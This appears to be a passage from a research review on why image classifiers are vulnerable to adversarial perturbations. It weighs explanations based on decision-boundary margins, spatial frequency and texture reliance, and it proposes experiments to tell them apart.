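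These figures describe how a successful attack changes texture. They don't show whether the original texture made the attack likely to succeed, which is what Ma and colleagues' explanation requires. The scans could be used to test that explanation, as well as the effects of object size and foreground-background contrast. The discs come in five diameters and two levels of contrast against the same plastic background, so success rates could be compared across these combinations with almost nothing else changing. Balli and colleagues report success rates only for all discs together.

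*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation for why medical classifiers are fragile. A nonrobust feature is a pattern that helps predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can change to indicate another class. People generally can't recognise such patterns. To test whether medical images contain them, Mouton and colleagues perturbed training images by up to 4/255 so that a network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class. They then relabelled each image with that wrong class and trained a new network on the relabelled images. To a doctor, the new training set would look like ordinary scans with random labels.

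The new network nevertheless did well on unaltered test images with their true labels. It scored 59.2% on tissue slides with nine classes (guessing would score 11%) and 81.6% on pneumonia X-rays (guessing would score 50%). It can only have learned this from the perturbations. The same was true to varying degrees on all five datasets in the study. Under a strong attack at 4/255, networks with ordinary training labelled almost no images correctly, while adversarially trained ones scored between 57% and 74%. However, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unattacked tissue slides from 88.6% to 76.1%.

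All of these images were only 32 pixels a side, too small to hold much fine tissue texture, yet ordinary networks failed on them completely. A medical classifier can therefore be fragile without fine texture, at least at a perturbation size of 4/255. Mouton and colleagues did not measure texture or compare medical images with natural ones. Earlier experiments of the same design had found nonrobust features in natural images too, so their presence in medical images doesn't explain why one kind of image would be easier to attack than the other.

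## Explanations from decision boundaries and spatial frequency

Small, faint or smooth objects could make a classifier easier to fool because they provide too little evidence for the correct class. They may also lack the fine detail that would mask a fine-grained perturbation. Liang and colleagues argue for both explanations, but their experiments don't separate the two. Research on texture bias suggests another possible explanation, that networks are less accurate when an object lacks the texture typical of its class.

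### Less evidence for the correct class

Liang and colleagues argue that shrinking or blurring an object removes information the classifier needs, which moves the image towards the decision boundary. Their finding that low-OTI images need smaller perturbations fits this argument but doesn't explain much, since vulnerability is defined as being close to the boundary. The explanation depends on whether making objects smaller or smoother narrows the gap between the correct class's score and the next-highest score.

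For a network, the linear formula holds approximately:

minimum perturbation ≈ lead / steepness

Steepness here means how much of the lead an attacker can remove by changing every pixel value by one brightness level in the most harmful direction. The table uses invented numbers.

| Picture | Lead | Steepness | Minimum perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dog | 3 | 3 | 1/255 |
| Large dog, same steepness | 6 | 3 | 2/255 |
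| Large dog, twice as steep | 6 | 6 | 1/255 |
| Large dog, four times as steep | 6 | 12 | 0.5/255 |

If the scores change equally steeply around both images, halving the evidence halves the minimum perturbation. If they change twice as steeply around the large dog, its advantage disappears, and if they change four times as steeply, it becomes the easier target.

Steepness could well increase with the amount of evidence. Many units in a network are inactive unless a pattern such as fur is present, and an inactive unit usually passes on no gradient. A large, shaggy dog activates more of them, which increases the lead but also gives an attacker more active units to exploit.

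A simple model shows when object size should matter. Suppose a network divides a picture into 50 patches and adds up their evidence. Each object patch adds 0.6 to the correct class's lead, and each background patch adds nothing. For each brightness level of change, an attacker can reduce the lead by 0.2 through an object patch and by 0.1 through a background patch.

- **Object of 5 patches:** the lead is 3 and the steepness is 5 × 0.2 + 45 × 0.1 = 5.5, so the minimum perturbation is about 0.5 levels.
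- **Object of 20 patches:** the lead is 12 and the steepness is 20 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.1 = 7, so the minimum perturbation is about 1.7 levels.

If the attacker can't use the background, the minimum perturbation is 3 levels for both objects (3/1 and 12/4). In this model, the small object is more vulnerable only because of the background around it. A rival class with a head start would also put small objects at a disadvantage. With a head start of 2, the minimum perturbation without background is 1/1 = 1 level for the small object and 10/4 = 2.5 levels for the large one.

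Ozbulak and colleagues' probability ratio, which reflects the lead, correlated with perturbation size at about −0.6. No study covered here reports how OTI relates to the lead or to steepness, although researchers could record both for every image they attack.

Some sharp rises in a model's loss may have little to do with the image. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* links such rises to perturbations that exploit flaws peculiar to one model. In one test, the researchers created perturbations that would not transfer to other models, then altered the attacked images with the random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. About 86% of the images returned to their correct label, compared with under 5% for ordinary PGD. Object size and texture may predict these fragile, model-specific errors poorly.

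### What blurring removes

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) tested how removing fine detail from images affects classification. A network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images labelled only 27.45% of heavily smoothed ones correctly. This supports the idea that smoothing moves images towards a decision boundary and often across it.

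However, a network trained on the smoothed images was only about 3 percentage points less accurate on the original test images than an ordinarily trained one. The smoothed images therefore contained nearly all the information needed to tell the classes apart. The ordinary network failed on them because its training had made it sensitive to fine detail.

A blurred picture of a rough object also differs from a clear picture of a smooth one, because real smoothness can help a network identify the object. For example, a network trained on photographs of whales can learn to treat smooth grey skin as evidence of a whale. Liang and colleagues' argument is therefore more convincing for sharp and blurred pictures of the same kind of dog than for pictures of a dog and a whale.

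### Spatial frequency and the idea of a shield

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness changes across an image. A wall with a few broad stripes has a low spatial frequency, and one with many narrow stripes has a high one. A wall of uniform brightness has a frequency of zero. In an image 224 pixels wide, the finest possible pattern alternates between black and white at every pixel, giving 112 pairs of stripes.

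Any picture is a sum of striped patterns of different widths, directions and strengths. The Fourier transform calculates these strengths. A low-pass filter keeps the broad patterns and removes the fine ones, which blurs the picture. A high-pass filter does the opposite and leaves mostly edges and fine texture.

Liang and colleagues say that adversarial perturbations tend to have much of their strength at middle and high frequencies. They argue that an object with strong fine texture can resist such perturbations, while a smooth one can't. Their score, OTI, measures only some of this texture, mainly the middle frequencies, because its Sobel filter misses the finest stripes and responds most strongly to those two pixels wide.

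In a linear classifier, a perturbation changes the score by the same amount whether it is added to gravel or to a clear sky, so texture can't shield an image. Gravel can be harder to misclassify only if its texture has already given the correct class a larger lead, which is the lack-of-evidence explanation again. For texture to have a separate shielding effect, it would have to reduce the steepness of the score, so that the same perturbation changes it less. This is possible in neural networks because they are not linear.

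In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) offer a suggestive comparison from a different task. They trained one network to hide a secret image as a faint, fine pattern in a cover image, and another to recover the secret. The table shows the average error per pixel value when the secret was a natural photograph.

| Cover image | Error in the recovered secret |
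|---|---|
| Plain colours | 1.85 |
| Natural photograph | 3.52 |
| Random noise | 98.33 |

Fine detail in the cover interfered with the hidden pattern, as the shielding idea would predict. But the recovery network produces an image rather than a label, and random noise is far rougher than any object. The more relevant comparison is between a plain cover and a natural photograph, where the difference was small.

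### Which frequencies attacks use

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) challenged the assumption that attacks depend on fine patterns. They measured the strength of PGD perturbations at each spatial frequency and found that, for an ordinarily trained network, it was spread evenly. The perturbations are therefore finer than natural photographs, whose strength is mostly at low frequencies, but they still contain many coarse patterns. Yin and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are "not strictly a high frequency phenomenon".

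They also added one striped pattern at a time to images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ordinary networks made many errors at every frequency tested except the lowest ones. An attacker who can't use fine patterns should therefore be able to find coarser ones that work.

Liang and colleagues support their explanation by citing *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, in which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the answer depends on the network. Chen's team attacked images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with a budget of 8/255 for the L-infinity attacks, then applied a low-pass filter to the attacked images and gradually let finer patterns back in.

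On ordinary convolutional networks, accuracy on the attacked CIFAR-10 images first rose to about 40%, then fell to zero. Accuracy was nearly the same on attacked and unattacked images when only the coarsest patterns were present, so most of the damage came from the middle and high frequencies. On vision transformers, accuracy was already 10 to 20 percentage points lower on attacked images when only coarse patterns were present. Chen, Yang and colleagues conclude that attacks on transformers work mainly through low and middle frequencies.

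A filter removes useful detail along with the perturbation, so they also swapped frequency bands between attacked and unattacked versions of the same image, which keeps every band present. The swaps confirmed that most of the attack's effect came from middle and high frequencies on an ordinary ResNet-18, and from low and middle frequencies on an adversarially trained one.

Both tests removed or swapped parts of perturbations that the attack had computed using every frequency, so neither shows what an attacker could do with coarse patterns alone. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) attacked the transformer ViT-B/16 within separate frequency ranges. Raising the budget from 0.001 to 0.01 (about 0.3/255 to 2.6/255) lowered accuracy by 16.1 points with low-frequency perturbations and 32.9 points with high-frequency ones. Fine perturbations can therefore harm a transformer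 more than coarse ones, although the paper found transformers less sensitive to fine perturbations than convolutional networks are.

### Results on larger photographs

The shielding idea has less support on ImageNet, where Liang and colleagues ran their main tests. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used a version of DeepFool that could change only one narrow range of frequencies at a time, and measured the smallest L2 perturbation that changed the label. On ImageNet and MNIST, much smaller perturbations were enough at low frequencies than at high ones. On CIFAR-10, the required size was roughly the same at all frequencies. Results from CIFAR-10 may therefore overstate how much high-frequency perturbations matter for larger photographs.

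They then swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the result. On ImageNet and MNIST, the frequencies at which the networks were easiest to fool largely swapped too. This is good evidence that networks are most sensitive at the frequencies that help them distinguish the training classes. Fine texture could therefore make a network easier to fool as well as protect it, because a network that has learned to use fine texture also becomes sensitive to small changes in it.

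*Hold me tight!* compares frequency ranges of equal size, but an image has many more fine patterns than coarse ones. Only a quarter of the patterns are in the lower half of the frequency range both horizontally and vertically. An unrestricted attack can combine many weak effects from the other three quarters, so fine patterns may matter more in total than any narrow range of them does.

*Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Two Adversarial Attacks* (2022) examined unrestricted attacks on ten convolutional ImageNet networks. BIM produced mostly low-frequency perturbations, while an evolutionary attack that uses only the network's outputs produced perturbations spread evenly over the frequencies. Removing low frequencies from the attacked images weakened both attacks more than removing any other frequency range.

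A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes a network's label for most images it is added to. Zhang and colleagues found that these patterns, by contrast, are strictly high-frequency. With a budget of 10/255, one such pattern changed the label of 86.67% of ImageNet validation images on ResNet-152. A pattern restricted to high frequencies still changed 78.4%. *It Is All About Data*, a survey by Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), reports, citing Zhang and colleagues, that these patterns fool networks more easily on images with mostly low-frequency content.

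Shielding is therefore most plausible for universal perturbations. Transferred perturbations might resemble them, since both have to work beyond the case they were computed for. One could test this by measuring the frequencies in Liang and colleagues' transferred perturbations and checking whether the gain from OTI is larger for the finer ones.

### Reliance on texture

Networks often use texture to identify objects. *Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which convolutional networks tended to label a cat-shaped figure with elephant skin as an elephant, while people usually called it a cat. If networks rely on texture this much, the correct class might score only slightly higher than the next class when an object lacks its usual texture.

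Hoak and colleagues looked for this effect in real photographs. They first showed networks hundreds of thousands of generated pictures of 56 textures, such as "grid" and "fluffy", and recorded which objects the networks predicted. They then assigned a texture to each ImageNet photograph and found the most common texture for each class. Networks were up to 66% more accurate on photographs with their class's most common texture than on the others, and confidence differed by up to 40%.

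The method itself produces part of these differences. Hoak and colleagues identified a photograph's texture by comparing the network's output for it with the network's outputs for the texture pictures. If a network mistakes a dog for a honeycomb, its output will resemble its output for a honeycomb texture, so the method will probably assign that texture to the dog. The error then seems to come from an unusual texture even if the dog's coat is normal. When ten graduate students chose between four textures for each photograph, they agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The assigned textures therefore have some connection to what people see, but they are not measured independently of the network's output.

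The same problem affects their results on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks confidently misclassify. More than 90% had a texture that didn't match their correct class. But these photographs were selected because networks misclassified them, and the method uses those wrong answers to identify texture.

Hoak and colleagues did not test computed perturbations, and they studied the kind of texture rather than its strength. A zebra with strong stripes and a dog under a strongly patterned blanket could have the same OTI, but only the zebra has a texture that a network would associate with its class. If reliance on texture explains vulnerability, a classifier should be easier to fool on the dog.

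*Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Two Adversarial Attacks* tested whether attacks work by changing texture. It compared 437 attacked images from each of two targeted attacks, with a budget of 8/255, and used BagNet-17, a network that classifies images from small patches, to locate changes in texture. The attacks weakened the texture of the original class, but the texture of the target class did not replace it where the original object was visible. No attacked image made another network in the texture test return the target class, even a network that relied heavily on texture.

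The paper concludes that texture change is a side effect of the attacks, not the way they work. Its evidence is fairly good that attacks don't work by adding the target class's texture, but weaker that removing the original texture doesn't help them. The original texture weakened in the same places where the perturbation most affected the attacked network, and perturbations reduced the original class's probability more in networks with a stronger texture bias. A smooth object might therefore be vulnerable because it has little texture for an attack to remove, even if the attack never adds a convincing new texture.

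### Predictions for adversarially trained networks

Adversarially trained networks are a useful test because they depend less on fine detail. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations computed on such a network are mostly low-frequency, like natural images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarial training increased the perturbation needed to fool the network at every frequency, but most at high ones. *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (2020) reports the same reliance on low frequencies in a ResNet-50 trained on larger photographs.

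If fine texture protects an object by masking fine perturbations, it should help little against coarse ones. If texture matters because networks rely on it, it should matter less after adversarial training, since adversarially trained networks rely more on shape. For these networks, the lack-of-evidence explanation predicts that small objects remain vulnerable but smoothness does less harm, because the networks make little use of fine detail.

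Low contrast may remain a problem even where smoothness doesn't. Yin and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on images with common corruptions but no adversarial attack, and the table shows the networks' accuracy.

| Pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |

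Blur lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about 24 percentage points and the adversarially trained network's by about 5. Fog lowered accuracy by about 6 points for the ordinary network and about 15 for the adversarially trained one. If these losses reflect a smaller lead for the correct class, smoothness should predict vulnerability better for ordinary networks, and faintness should matter relatively more after adversarial training. This can't be tested with OTI, because blur and fog both lower it.

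Xiong and colleagues report that adversarially trained models lose accuracy on high-frequency images. This finding seems to conflict with Liang and colleagues' results, in which attacks on such models succeeded more often on low-OTI images.

The survey's claim comes from Chen, Ren and Yan (2022), in *Rethinking and Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They measured how much each frequency contributes to a network's output by removing it from many combinations of frequencies and averaging the change in output. Across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the influence of high frequencies on an ordinary network had a correlation of −0.88 with the accuracy of an adversarially trained network under attack. High frequencies mattered more for the bird, cat, deer and dog classes, which were also easier to attack than the car, ship and truck classes.

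However, this measures how much a network uses fine detail, not how much fine detail a picture contains. A smooth-coated cat might have little texture, but the network may still need the whiskers to tell it from a dog. Chen, Ren and Yan also found large differences between individual images. In their ImageNet examples, low frequencies helped a network recognise a goldfish, while high frequencies helped it recognise a shark. The comparison of ten classes therefore doesn't show that a more textured cat is easier to attack than a smoother one. The comparison also counts errors the network made before the attack.

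Liang and colleagues' result isn't a clear test either. Their transferred perturbations may have used fine patterns that the adversarially trained targets ignore. The fog results also suggest that initial errors could inflate the success rate most on faint images. Both findings could be correct without supporting any of the explanations.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions, but researchers have tested them only indirectly.

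| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence | Low-OTI images have a smaller lead, and OTI predicts little once lead and steepness are known | The lead predicts perturbation size, but its relation to OTI is untested |
| No fine texture to mask the perturbation | Texture protects against fine perturbations more than coarse ones, even if it doesn't help identify the object | Texture disrupts hidden images, but its effect on classification is untested |
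| Reliance on texture | Objects with an unusual texture are easier to attack, even if that texture is strong | Unusual texture is linked to ordinary errors, but its effect on attacks is untested |

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues already measured the smallest perturbation needed to fool the classifier for many images in each frequency range, but did not relate the results to texture or object size. Researchers could test the shielding idea with little extra work by calculating the average texture inside each object and comparing it with the perturbation needed at low and high frequencies. If texture shields the object, the relation should be strong for high-frequency perturbations and weak for low-frequency ones. If the two relations are about equally strong, a larger lead is the more likely reason, because it would increase the perturbation needed at every frequency.

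Researchers could go further by editing pictures. They could add a faint texture to an object, choosing one that leaves the network's lead unchanged, and attack the picture again. If the minimum perturbation grew, the texture must have lowered the steepness, because the lead stayed the same. Repeating this with textures typical of the correct class and of other classes would show whether the kind of texture matters as well as its strength. Running all the attacks on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, with perturbations computed directly on each, would avoid the problem with the transferred attacks.
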